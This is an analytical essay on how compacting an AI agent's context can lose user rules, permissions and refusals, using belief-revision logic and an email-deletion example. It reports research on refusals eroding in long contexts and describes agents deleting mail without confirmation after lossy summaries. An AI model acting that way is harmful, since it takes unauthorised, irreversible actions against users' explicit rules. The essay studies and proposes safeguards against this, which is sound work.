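Line 10 shows why the continuations matter. Suppose that in one history the agent has proposed deleting 212 promotional emails, and in another it has proposed deleting everything older than 2020. A compactor summarises both as "the agent has made a proposal and is waiting for an answer". The omitted details matter once the user writes "yes, go ahead". Until then the agent may delete nothing in either history, but afterwards the two histories permit different deletions.

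Comparing the conclusions that follow from the history with those that follow from the summary may not reveal a missing rule. If the summary records a user's confirmation but omits the rule requiring it, the conclusions will match until the user withdraws the confirmation.

Testing cannot prove a summary safe, because one bad continuation is enough to prove it unsafe and nobody can list everything a user might say next. Experiments such as Chen's try only a few continuations, chosen for their difficulty, so an agent that passes may still fail on others.

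If space is short, a designer can let the summary leave it unclear whether the user has confirmed a deletion. The agent can then assume that she hasn't and ask again, which wastes her time but deletes nothing. Duties to act have no such safe default, because an agent that forgets it promised to send a contract by five o'clock will do nothing and break the promise.

### The smallest sufficient memory

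Mathematics gives the exact amount that the agent has to remember for any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of states and reads events one at a time. Its current state and the next event determine its next state, and its designer marks some states as acceptable.

Two histories are equivalent under a rule if, whatever happens next, either both extended histories obey the rule or neither does. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton can check the rule exactly when the histories fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each class (the Myhill–Nerode theorem).

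If two histories put an automaton in the same state, it will treat them alike from then on, so they must be equivalent. An automaton therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. This number is also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as the states. Adding the same event to two equivalent histories gives two equivalent histories, so each class and event lead to a single next class.

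Take the rule "no deletion before a one-time confirmation". The events are c (the user confirms), d (the agent deletes) and o (anything else).

| State | Histories in this state | Next state after c | After d | After o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No confirmation and no deletion | Free | Violated | Waiting |
| Free | A confirmation came before any deletion | Free | Free | Free |
| Violated | A deletion came before any confirmation | Violated | Violated | Violated |

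Every history belongs to exactly one of these states, so three are enough. Merging any two would lose information about whether the agent breaks the rule. A deletion would break the rule in Waiting but not in Free. In Violated, the agent has already broken the rule, even if it does nothing more.

Whether the agent needs the third state depends on its duties. If it only has to determine whether it may delete mail now, the two states "confirmed" and "not yet confirmed" are enough. But an agent that has deleted mail without permission should tell the user and try to restore the mail, so it has to remember the breach.

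A rule with three possible states fits into two bits. Ten independent rules of this kind, say one for each of ten folders, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, which fit into 16 bits. Even a short summary has far more room than that, so lack of room does not explain why compactors lose such rules.

The theorem assumes that the rule is fixed in advance and built into the machine. But Yue typed her rule into a chat, where she could have typed any other. Histories that contain different rules are not equivalent, so the summary has to include the rule as well as its current state.

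Some rules need more memory. Under "delete no more messages than I have approved", a history with five approvals differs from one with six, because a sixth deletion is allowed only after six approvals. The same holds for any two numbers of approvals, so histories fall into infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton can check the rule for histories of every length. In a mailbox of 460 messages, though, the agent has to remember only a number from 0 to 460, which takes nine bits. "Never delete mail from anyone I have named" needs more memory than that. If there are 200 possible senders, the user could have named any of 2²⁰⁰ groups, and for any two groups, some deletion is allowed under one and forbidden under the other. No compactor can therefore guarantee a correct record in fewer than 200 bits. A summary that mentions only "certain protected senders" will fail for some of those groups.

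### Why a rule is not a belief

Writing Yue's instruction as d→c was convenient for studying what follows from what, but treating it as a belief leads to two bad inferences. Suppose the agent notices that it has deleted mail from the inbox. From d and d→c it can infer c, that the user must have confirmed. Or suppose it knows that she has not confirmed, so that its base is {d→c, ¬c}, and then learns d. These three sentences cannot all be true. Revision requires the agent to accept d and give up one of the others, so it could respond to its own breach by dropping the rule. Unlike a belief, which evidence can refute, a rule normally stays in force after it is broken, until its scope ends or someone with authority lifts it.

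The standard theory of belief change grew partly out of work on rules. Before they joined Gärdenfors to develop it, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied legal codes in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, including derogation, the act by which an authority removes a norm from a code. Derogation is difficult because the unwanted norm may not be written in the code, but follow only from several other norms together. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a code stating that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. The legislature then enacts a rule that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each older rule alone, but contradicts what they imply together. Lawmakers could drop the first, the second or both, and logic alone does not determine which.

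Lawyers also distinguish between a rule's validity, meaning that it belongs to the code, and its efficacy, meaning that it currently has effects. A suspended rule is valid but not effective. If the user in the inbox example writes "no need to ask me today", she suspends line 2 without repealing it. If a summariser records the rule as lifted, the summary will be wrong tomorrow, when the rule applies again. A suspended rule therefore has to survive compression, along with the condition for its return. Maranhão and colleagues note that even a repealed rule can still apply to what people did before the repeal, and an agent may likewise have to account for deletions it made before a rule was repealed.

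When rules conflict, courts prefer the higher authority to the lower, the later rule to the earlier, and the specific rule to the general. Authority overrides the other two criteria, which is another reason to record who issued each rule. But the other two can conflict. Suppose the user says "never touch Lena's mail" and a week later says "delete everything from before 2020". The first instruction is more specific and the second is more recent. The law has no fixed answer to this, so a summariser should keep both instructions, with their dates, rather than choose between them, so that the agent can ask the user.

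The wording of a rule matters even when another wording would have the same effect today. Maranhão and colleagues compare two versions of a criminal code that protects people below the age of legal competence, set at 14. The second version also writes the number 14 into the offence. The two codes impose the same obligations until the legislature raises the age of competence to 16. The protected age then rises to 16 under the first version, but lawyers can argue about whether it does under the second. A summariser creates the same problem when it replaces "send payroll files only to people on the approved list" with "don't send payroll files to Marco".

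Logicians can avoid the bad inferences by writing a rule as a pair. In input/output logic, which Makinson developed with Leendert van der Torre, the pair (¬c, ¬d) means that when the user has not confirmed, the agent must not delete. The rule outputs the obligation ¬d when the input is the fact ¬c. It outputs nothing when the input is d, so the agent can no longer infer from its own deletion that the user must have confirmed.

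*AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) shows that contraction becomes harder when it applies to rules written as pairs. Methods designed for belief bases mostly carry over to lists of rules, but those designed for belief sets, which contain all their consequences, carry over much less well. In particular, the agent's way of reasoning determines whether the recovery postulate holds, meaning that giving something up and adding it back restores everything.

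Suppose the user's rule is "never delete anything", and she then lifts it for promotional mail. Removing the whole rule would leave her other mail unprotected, but contracting the closed set can keep a weaker rule, "don't delete mail that isn't promotional". If she later forbids deleting promotional mail again, whether the two rules together restore the original depends on the logic. In the simplest input/output logic, a rule applies only if its condition follows from the facts. When the agent has not yet classified a message, neither condition follows, so nothing forbids deleting it. A slightly stronger logic, called basic output, does restore the original rule because it lets the agent reason by cases. The message is either promotional or not, and deleting it is forbidden either way. Since nobody can be sure that a language model will reason by cases when it matters, restoring the user's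 original sentence is safer than reassembling it from the two rules.

### Rules that say "until"

The formula d→c leaves out the "until" in Yue's instruction, but linear temporal logic can express it. This logic treats time as an infinite sequence of steps and adds operators such as U, for "until". The formula ¬d U c is true of a timeline if c is true at some step and d is false at every earlier step.

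This differs slightly from Yue's instruction because the formula also implies that the user will eventually confirm, which Yue did not promise. The better translation is (¬d U c) ∨ G¬d, where G means "at every step". Under this formula, the agent either refrains from deleting until she confirms or never deletes.

Even this formula resolves an ambiguity in her words. She may have meant that one confirmation would cover the rest of the job, or that the agent should ask before each batch. Once she has approved one batch and the agent has deleted it, the agent may continue under the first reading but must wait for another confirmation under the second. Paraphrasing her words as "the user has approved deletion" assumes the first reading without stating the assumption. This is a good reason to keep the original words whenever the scope of a rule is unclear.

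The times of events can matter too. Belief revision theorists distinguish revision, which is learning more about an unchanged situation, from update, which is learning that the situation has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that handles both by attaching a time to each sentence. Suppose the agent deletes a message at noon and the user first confirms at one o'clock. If the summary records only that the user has confirmed and the agent has deleted a message, the deletion looks authorised. Including the times would show that the agent committed a breach by deleting the message before the user confirmed.

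Giving up a belief expressed in temporal logic is harder than checking whether an agent has kept a rule. *Constructive Preference Relations* (Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2026) studies contraction for an agent whose beliefs describe a set of possible timelines. To stop believing a sentence, the agent adds some timelines on which the sentence is false, choosing the most plausible ones according to a preference relation. If for every such timeline there is another such timeline that is more plausible, the agent has no best one to add and goes on believing the sentence.

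Gaißer and colleagues represent preference relations by Büchi automata, finite automata that read infinite sequences. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every relation of this kind, whether the contraction will always succeed. They also describe several families of relations for which success is guaranteed. A designer can therefore choose a relation from one of these families, but cannot count on a program to check an arbitrary one.

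Most compaction does not run into this limit. The three-state automaton can check "no deletion before confirmation", and lifting the rule means deleting one item from a list. The undecidability result matters when someone stores a full temporal theory and wants to remove an arbitrary consequence of it, which is a good reason not to store an agent's rules that way.

### Refusals and their reasons

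A refusal consists of a verdict and a reason, and the reason is usually a rule and a fact. In line 7, the agent refused to forward the payroll file to Marco. The rule is that the agent may forward the file to him only if he is on the approved list, the fact is that he isn't on it, and the verdict is not to forward the file. If someone makes the request again, the agent's response depends on which of these the summary kept.

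| The summary keeps | Marco is still not approved | Marco has since been approved |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict only, {¬f} | Refuses but can't explain why | Refuses wrongly |
| The reason only, {f→a, ¬a} | Refuses, if it draws the conclusion again | Forwards the file |
| Both, as separate sentences, {f→a, ¬a, ¬f} | Refuses and can explain | Refuses wrongly |
| Both, with the verdict marked as depending on the reason | Refuses and can explain | Forwards the file |

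In the third row, when the agent learns that Marco is on the list, it replaces ¬a with a and has {f→a, a, ¬f}. These sentences are consistent, so the agent doesn't have to drop its old verdict, ¬f. Keeping both parts helps only if the summary also records that the agent refused *because* Marco was not approved.

A refusal recorded without its reason also covers the wrong cases. "Don't send the payroll file to Marco" doesn't stop the agent from sending the file to Marco's colleague, who isn't approved either. If the summariser shortens the rule to "don't email Marco", the agent will refuse to send him a lunch invitation.

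Keeping the verdict is useful because a model may not reach the same conclusion every time. Suppose an agent that kept only the reason for a refusal refuses nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent. Over five requests, the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A recorded verdict gives it an earlier decision to be consistent with. The verdict is also worth keeping when it took a lot of work to reach, for example if the agent read forty emails before concluding that an invoice was fraudulent.

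Someone also has to confirm that the reason for a refusal no longer applies. If Marco emails to say he is now approved, the agent should still check the approved list. A good record of a refusal therefore includes what would reopen the question and who can make that happen, as in "refused because Marco is not on the approved list; check the list if asked again".

Agents may also follow this wording more reliably in long contexts, where Gamage found that a prohibition weakened while requirements held. The wording replaces a bare verdict, which is a prohibition, with a requirement such as "Check the list before sending payroll files." Nobody has yet tested whether rephrasing refusals this way makes agents keep to them.

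Models learn some refusals in training, so those refusals do not depend on the history. By the third sorting question, such a refusal looks safe to drop, because the model can reach it again unaided. Compaction did little harm to refusals like this in Chen's experiment. How safe it is to drop them depends on whether the model refuses reliably late in a long job.

The evidence on whether refusals survive in long contexts is mixed. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 per cent without padding to about 40 per cent with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent according to the abstract, or to about half its starting rate according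 to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

More refusals do not necessarily mean more caution. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 per cent, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment lengthened the context with padding, whereas compaction shortens it. Still, an agent's context is longest just before compaction. If the agent refused something early in the job, recording the refusal is safer than assuming it would refuse again.

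In a small share of cases, the agents began a harmful task and refused partway through. By then an agent may already have gathered information or called a tool. The record of such a refusal has to include what the agent did before refusing, or it will give the impression that the agent did nothing.

### Tracking reasons or keeping conclusions

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs to keep its reasons for a belief. In a foundations theory, a belief is justified only while a reason for it still holds, so a rational agent has to keep track of its reasons. In a coherence theory, a belief is justified if it fits well with everything else the agent believes, and the agent may forget how it came to hold it.

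Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, described in 1979, follows the foundations approach. It stores each belief with one or more justifications. Each justification has one list of beliefs the system must hold and a second list of beliefs it must not hold. For line 7, the first list would contain "payroll files go only to people on the approved list" and the second would contain "Marco is on the approved list". The verdict is "in" as long as at least one justification is satisfied. When Marco joins the approved list, the justification fails and the verdict goes "out". The program keeps the verdict stored, so if Marco later leaves the approved list, it comes back "in" without any new reasoning.

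Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986), mainly on the grounds that people can't remember all their reasons and would clutter their minds by trying. They may therefore keep a belief whose origins they have forgotten, but they should give it up if they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. Gärdenfors also defended coherence. AGM belief sets contain no record of reasons, but he argued that ranking beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them can serve much of the same purpose.

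The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating belief bases with foundations theories and belief sets with coherence theories, because a coherentist would not count every trivial consequence in a belief set as support for the rest. Belief bases also differ from foundations theories because a base can contain both a verdict and its reason without any sign that one depends on the other, as in the third row of the table.

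Ordinary compaction works much as Harman recommends, keeping conclusions and dropping the arguments for them. His argument from limited memory applies well to a context window, but his condition for giving up beliefs is hard to apply after compaction. Suppose the agent learns that the approved list it consulted was out of date. To reconsider its refusal, it has to know that the refusal depended on that list, and the summary left this out. The loss rarely matters for a fact such as the date of the lease, which the agent can check again, but it matters a great deal for refusals and permissions, and recording the reason takes only a clause.

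There is also a computational argument for tracking reasons. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, and that the theory offers little guidance on data structures or on where an agent's preferences should come from. The programs of the 1970s and early 1980s lacked a general theory, but their designers built them to run, and Almeida and Casals think people building agents can still learn from them.

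Recording reasons does not guarantee that a language model will use them properly. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, November 2026) tested what models do when someone withdraws the support for a conclusion. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidates A, B and C scored 7, 9 and 5, and B had priority. The model chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again. The answer should still have been B, because B also had the highest score.

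Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all got the first question right. After a reason was withdrawn, their average accuracy was 46.7 per cent when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1 per cent when it should have changed. The models often dropped the conclusion along with the reason, even though another reason for it was still available. The pattern was similar in two harder tests of logical reasoning, at 30.9 against 81.3 per cent and 28.6 against 42.3 per cent, but a test of tracking changing situations showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

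People are known to make the opposite error. In psychology experiments in the 1970s, experimenters gave students invented scores on a judgement task, then told them the scores were fake. The students still went on believing that their ability was high or low. Harman took such results as evidence that people don't keep track of their reasons for believing things.

Letting the models write out a short line of reasoning raised accuracy on the simple task from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent when the answer should have stayed the same. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks, compared with 1.4 for a general instruction to be accurate. Fine-tuning those five models on a task raised their accuracy on it by 31 to 53 points, again when the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on the simple task added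 only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks.

The worrying case is a refusal with two independent reasons. Suppose an agent refused to send Marco the payroll file because he was not on the approved list and because the file contained tax numbers that may not leave the company. Marco then joins the list, and the user asks again. Doyle's program would keep the refusal "in", since its second justification still holds. A model that behaved as these ten did on the priority task might well send the file. This is an extrapolation, because Park and colleagues tested small models on puzzles with all the evidence still in the context, not on refusals or compacted histories.

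A summary can reduce the risk by listing the two reasons separately and stating that either is enough. A designer who doesn't trust the model to make that inference can store the reasons as data and have an ordinary program check whether any still holds.

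## Removing one statement, and restoring it later

Deleting a statement from an agent's list of commitments may not be enough to give it up, because other statements on the list may still imply it. Contraction must also remove or weaken enough of those statements that they no longer do.

### Six postulates for giving up a belief

Gärdenfors proposed six basic postulates for contracting a belief set K by a sentence p. In the table, ∉ means "is not in" and ⊆ means "is part of".

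| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K÷p | The agent no longer believes p |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | If the agent didn't believe p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K÷p = K÷q | The wording of p makes no difference |
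| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores every original belief |

A summariser can easily break these rules. Wang and colleagues' summary broke inclusion when it turned "suggest deletions" into "delete". Vacuity is just as easy to break. If someone tells a model to remove everything about a cancelled trip from a history that never mentions one, the model should return the history unchanged, but a model that rewrites the whole text will probably lose something.

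The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection to Inclusion, which is that people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, so the result should arguably include what they learned. For example, an agent that stops believing Marco is on the approved list should also record that the list it consulted was out of date. In the theory's terms, this is a contraction plus an addition, and designers usually want both.

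Of the six postulates, only recovery keeps losses small when an agent gives up a belief. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, by Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, describes an operation that leaves K alone if p is not in it and otherwise throws away everything except logical truths. This operation satisfies closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality, but not recovery.

### Building a contraction step by step

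Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also described a way to carry out a contraction, called partial meet contraction. It works on belief sets and on bases, and a base is easier to follow. Take these three sentences:

- t: this is the test inbox
- t→f: if this is the test inbox, nothing here matters
- r: the agent deletes only if the user has confirmed (short for d→c)

Together, t and t→f imply f ("nothing here matters"). The agent then finds a letter from the tax office in the inbox and has to give up f, which is not on the list.

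It starts by finding the largest subsets of the base that do not imply f, called remainders. There are two, {t, r} and {t→f, r}. Each is as large as possible, because putting the missing sentence back would bring f back as well. Next, a selection function, written γ, picks one or more of the remainders. The agent then keeps the sentences that all the selected remainders have in common. In symbols, with A⊥p for the set of remainders,

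A÷p = ⋂γ(A⊥p).

| Selected | The agent keeps | What it now believes |
|---|---|---|
| {t, r} | t, r | This is the test inbox, but the mail in it may matter |
| {t→f, r} | t→f, r | Test mail doesn't matter, but this may not be the test inbox |
| Both | r | Neither t nor t→f is certain |

Every choice keeps the rule r, so an agent that misjudges why the tax letter is there may have a wrong belief about the inbox, but it will still ask before deleting.

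Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. They leave the selection function to the designer, who can, for example, rank beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them.

Two supplementary postulates further constrain the selection when the agent has to give up a conjunction p∧q, for example because a user says that one of two rules, p and q, no longer holds but doesn't say which. Under conjunctive overlap, the agent keeps every statement that it would keep both when giving up p alone and when giving up q alone. Under conjunctive inclusion, if the agent loses p in giving up p∧q, it also loses everything it would have lost by giving up p alone. An operation meets all eight postulates exactly when its selection function always picks the best remainders according to a transitive preference,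 meaning that if remainder A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

### Why the rule was safe

The rule r survived because it plays no part in implying f. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson turned this idea into a postulate called relevance. If the agent drops a sentence q from a base A in order to give up p, there has to be a set A′ such that

A÷p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, where A′ does not imply p, but A′ together with q does.

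We start from what the agent kept, possibly restoring some of the other sentences it dropped, until p does not follow but would follow if q were restored too. This is easy for t, since {t→f, r} does not imply f until t is added. It is impossible for r, because no subset of the base starts to imply f when r is added.

A weaker postulate, core-retainment, requires only that A′ be some part of the base. It doesn't have to include what the agent kept. The difference shows up when p follows in more than one way. Suppose an agent's notes contain four lines:

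- Marco is a manager.
- Managers may see staff records.
- Managers sit on the staffing committee.
- Committee members may see staff records.

The agent learns that it was wrong to think Marco may see staff records. If it drops "Marco is a manager", neither route leads to that conclusion. Core-retainment would also allow it to drop the line about committee members, since that line helped to support the conclusion. Relevance would not, because the committee line and the other remaining lines don't lead to the conclusion without "Marco is a manager".

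Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, relevance and uniformity. Uniformity means that if every part of the base that implies p also implies q, and vice versa, then giving up p has the same result as giving up q. In the inbox example, f and t∧f are different sentences, but the same parts of the base imply both, so giving up either leaves the same sentences.

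Relevance is the most useful of these postulates for checking a memory system, because it applies to a finite list of sentences and requires a reason for each loss. Given a log of what the agent meant to give up and what it dropped, a checker can ask how each missing line helped to support the unwanted statement. If a line didn't help, the agent should have kept it. The test needs a specific statement to remove, so relevance permits no losses when the only reason for dropping anything is that the context window is full.

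### Two sentences joined by "and"

Now suppose an earlier compaction merged two of the three sentences, so that the summary reads "This is the test inbox, and the agent must ask before deleting". The base is now {t∧r, t→f}. It has the same consequences as before, but the remainders for f are {t∧r} and {t→f}.

| Selected | With t and r separate | With t and r merged |
|---|---|---|
| The remainder that keeps t | Rule kept | Rule kept |
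| The remainder that keeps t→f | Rule kept | Rule lost |
| Both | Rule kept | Rule lost |

If the agent decides that this isn't the test inbox, it drops t∧r and loses the rule too. This contraction satisfies Hansson's postulates, including relevance, which allows the agent to drop t∧r because that sentence helps to imply f. The fault is in the earlier summary, and nobody could have detected it by comparing the summary's consequences with those of the original.

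If the agent gives up t, the merged base has only one remainder, {t→f}, so the agent has to lose the rule as well. English makes this kind of merging easy. A note such as "test inbox, ask first" looks like one thought, and a model that later learns the inbox is real may well delete or rewrite the whole note.

A single rule can be equivalent to two rules joined by "and". Yue's instruction covered both archiving and deleting. If a stands for "the agent archives mail", the instruction is (d∨a)→c, which is logically equivalent to d→c and a→c together. If the user later lifts the rule for archiving only, an agent that stored the instruction as one sentence has to drop it, because it implies a→c, and this leaves deletion unprotected too. An agent that stored d→c and a→c separately loses only a→c.

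A summariser should write each rule as its own entry, separate from the facts around it, and split a rule that covers several actions into one entry for each action. It can keep the user's original words beside these entries to settle questions about scope. But it must keep an "if … then" rule whole. For example, an agent that stores "delete freely" without "if this is the test inbox" has a much more dangerous permission than the one the user gave.

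Summarisers should also keep redundant rules. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (Binnewies, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) describes someone who plans to drive to San Francisco for the New Year fireworks. This person believes that the city cancels the fireworks if there is heavy fog, and that there will be no fog. Then the forecast predicts fog. One established revision method, which considers only the combined meaning of the beliefs, leaves the person believing that there will be fog but with no opinion about the fireworks. The cancellation rule is lost because "there will be no fog" already implied "if there is fog, the city cancels the fireworks", so the rule added nothing to the combined meaning. The rule d→c is redundant in the same way once the user has confirmed.

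### What recovery requires

Recovery can fail on a base. If the agent in the inbox example keeps {t→f, r} and later accepts f again, it does not get t back, because nothing it kept leads from f ("nothing here matters") to t ("this is the test inbox"). If it had kept {t, r}, adding f would have restored everything, because f implies t→f.

For a belief set, one can work out exactly what recovery requires. A sentence q follows from K÷p together with p if and only if p→q follows from K÷p alone. By closure, K÷p contains everything that follows from it. So adding p restores every original belief exactly when

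K÷p contains p→q for every q in K.

Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, traces recovery to these conditionals. A conditional p→q needs attention only where the agent removed q, because p→q follows from q. In the inbox example, an agent that gives up t has to keep f→t ("if nothing here matters, this is the test inbox"). Nobody told the agent this, and it is in K only because t is.

Partial meet contraction on a belief set always keeps these conditionals. Suppose a remainder of K lacked p→q for some q in K. Since K contains q, it also contains p→q. The remainder is as large as it can be without implying p, so adding p→q would make it imply p. The remainder must therefore imply (p→q)→p, which is equivalent to p, because if p is false then p→q is true and the whole conditional is false. So the remainder would already imply p, which contradicts its definition.

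Alchourrón and Makinson published essentially this proof in 1982. The philosopher Neil Tennant claimed in 1997 that it contained a mistake. Olsson replied in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery* that Tennant had overlooked the requirement that remainders be as large as possible. The proof fails for bases because a base containing q need not contain p→q.

The same result is easier to picture with models, the assignments of true and false that make a set of sentences true. Giving up a belief means admitting more possibilities, so contraction adds models. Under recovery, p is false in every added model. If p were true in one of them, adding p back would not remove that model, and the agent would end up less certain than it began.

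The atoms t, f, d and c have 16 possible assignments, and three of them satisfy the original base {t, t→f, r}. Keeping only {t, r} allows three more, all with f false. Keeping only {t→f, r} instead allows six more, three of which have f true and t false. Those three remain possible when the agent accepts f again, so the agent doesn't recover t. The sentence f→t would exclude them.

Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Forgetting complex propositions*, prove a version of recovery in this way for an agent's knowledge. To make the agent forget a sentence, they add copies of the situations the agent considers possible, changed so that the sentence is false in them. Announcing the sentence again deletes every situation in which it is false, so the agent knows what it knew before.

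Recovery does not ensure that an agent keeps much in the meantime. Suppose the agent selects all the remainders of the closed set, which is called full meet contraction. It then adds all eight assignments in which f is false to its three original models. In two of the eight, the agent deletes mail without confirmation, so it no longer has the rule r. It keeps only f→r, "if nothing here matters, ask before deleting". When it accepts f again, only the three original models remain, and the rule returns. The contraction satisfies recovery, but the agent lacked the rule the whole time it thought the mail might matter. Olsson accepts that full meet contraction can lose an unreasonable amount, and notes that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson had said so in 1985. He treats recovery as perhaps necessary for small losses, but not sufficient.

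Relevance does not protect the rule here either. The belief set contains r→f, since f alone implies it. Adding r to r→f gives f, so in a closed set r counts as helping to imply f. Almost any belief has trivial consequences like this. Binnewies and colleagues explain that on closed sets that satisfy closure, inclusion and vacuity, relevance is equivalent to recovery. Relevance protects unrelated rules when it is applied to a list of sentences that someone actually wrote down, rather than to a closed set.

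### Why recovery need not shorten anything

Satisfying recovery can prevent an agent from compressing its history. In the inbox example, the agent drops t but has to add f→t, so it still has three sentences. In general, an agent that drops many sentences can satisfy recovery by storing one conditional, "if p, then" followed by everything it dropped, but this is slightly longer than the text it replaces.

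A cleverer encoding cannot avoid this in general. Suppose two different belief sets both contain p. If removing p from each gave the same result, adding p back would give a single belief set, which could not equal both originals. Recovery therefore requires different originals to give different results. This makes contraction by p lossless, and lossless compression can save space only where the original was repetitive. The future-behaviour test is much less strict, because it lets some different histories share a summary.

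### Cleopatra's children and other objections

Hansson's best-known objection to recovery concerns someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (g). A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child (s∨g). Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery, she must now believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for that was the novel.

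This happens because she originally believed s∧g, so recovery makes her keep the conditional (s∨g)→(s∧g), "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". She would never have accepted that conditional by itself.

In Hansson's second example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. After receiving new information, this person gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and so must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. The person then learns that George is a shoplifter. Because shoplifters are criminals, recovery restores the belief that George is a mass murderer.

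Makinson answered in 1997 by distinguishing a bare set of beliefs from one that also records why someone holds each belief. He thought recovery was appropriate for a bare set. In the Cleopatra example, however, our intuition relies on knowing that both beliefs came from the novel, which the belief set does not record.

Glaister (2000), in *Recovery Recovered*, argues instead that the examples misdescribe what the person gives up. People who say they no longer believe something often mean more than they say, and the context shows how much more. On this view, the reader of the novel gives up everything she believed on its authority, including the odd conditional, not only the statement that Cleopatra had a child. In a review of the paper, Makinson suggests that the two answers may have common ground, because the context may show that someone is giving up a belief together with everything that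 depends on it.

Chopra and colleagues hold that recovery should apply if the same source first caused the agent to give up a belief and then reinstated it. If the friend admits that she was wrong and that Cleopatra had children after all, the reader no longer has a reason to doubt the son and the daughter. If a different source reports a child, the friend's remark that the book is a novel still stands. Their condition doesn't settle every case, though. The friend might say, "It is a novel, but she did have a child", which withdraws her claim about children but not her claim about the book.

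Other critics reject recovery even for bare belief sets. *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition* (2003) argues that a larger belief set may have no more informational value than a smaller one, so an agent that drops the extra sentences has lost nothing worth keeping. Hansson concludes in *Recovery and epistemic residue* that recovery is reasonable for closed sets only as an idealisation, meaning "a useful over-simplification".

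It is surprisingly hard to drop recovery and keep the rest of the theory. Core-retainment looks weaker and more plausible, but on belief sets it implies recovery. By the equivalence used above, adding p→q to a set that doesn't imply p never makes it imply p, so core-retainment doesn't permit the agent to remove p→q. Chopra and colleagues take this as a reason to keep accepting recovery, but it could equally be a reason to stop working with closed sets.

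Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative called severe withdrawal, which avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up means giving up the other too. Fermé's less drastic method contracts K by p, separately contracts K by one unwanted conditional p→q, and keeps what the two results share. In Cleopatra's case this removes (s∨g)→(s∧g). The method satisfies the other five postulates, but someone has to know where the beliefs came from to choose which conditional to remove.

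Makinson's distinction answers most of the question for agents. A good summary records sources and reasons, so it is not a bare set, and his defence of recovery does not apply to it. A summary without them might qualify as a bare set, but in the history it summarises, one email still supported two claims. The restored beliefs don't become more reliable just because the agent can't see that connection.

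### A suspended rule and a discredited email

Recovery gives the right answer when a user suspends a rule and then reinstates it. Suppose an agent must not delete or archive mail without confirmation. The user says "no need to ask about deletions for this batch", and afterwards, "ask me about deletions again". She expects everything to be as it was before the batch.

If the agent stored the whole rule as one sentence, (d∨a)→c, base contraction makes it drop that sentence to give up d→c, and the rule on archiving is lost too. When she reinstates d→c, the agent writes down only that, so archiving remains unprotected for the rest of the job. Recovery would have required the agent to keep a conditional that restores the rule on archiving as well. But if the agent stored d→c and a→c separately, it drops only d→c and later puts it back. The base is then the same as before, and archiving was protected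 throughout. Storing the rules separately gives the benefit of recovery here without the extra conditional. This works whenever the statement to be removed is stored separately and doesn't follow from the rest of the base.

For facts from an unreliable source, recovery gives the wrong answer. Suppose an email that appears to come from the user's accountant says that invoices 101 and 102 have both been paid. The agent then discovers that a stranger sent it, and stops believing that either invoice has been paid. Later the bank confirms payment of one of the two, without saying which. Under recovery, the agent concludes that both have been paid. If it then deletes both reminders, the user will miss a payment.

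Base contraction handles this case correctly. The agent drops the two sentences about the invoices, and when it later adds "101 or 102 has been paid", nothing more follows. Chopra and colleagues' condition gives the same result, because the bank is not the source that discredited the email.

Now suppose it turns out that the accountant did send the email, from a new address. The agent should then believe again that both invoices have been paid, and the simple base contraction cannot do that because it kept no record of them. A better base separates the claims from the trust in their source. Let g mean "this email is genuine", and store three lines:

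- g
- If g, invoice 101 has been paid.
- If g, invoice 102 has been paid.

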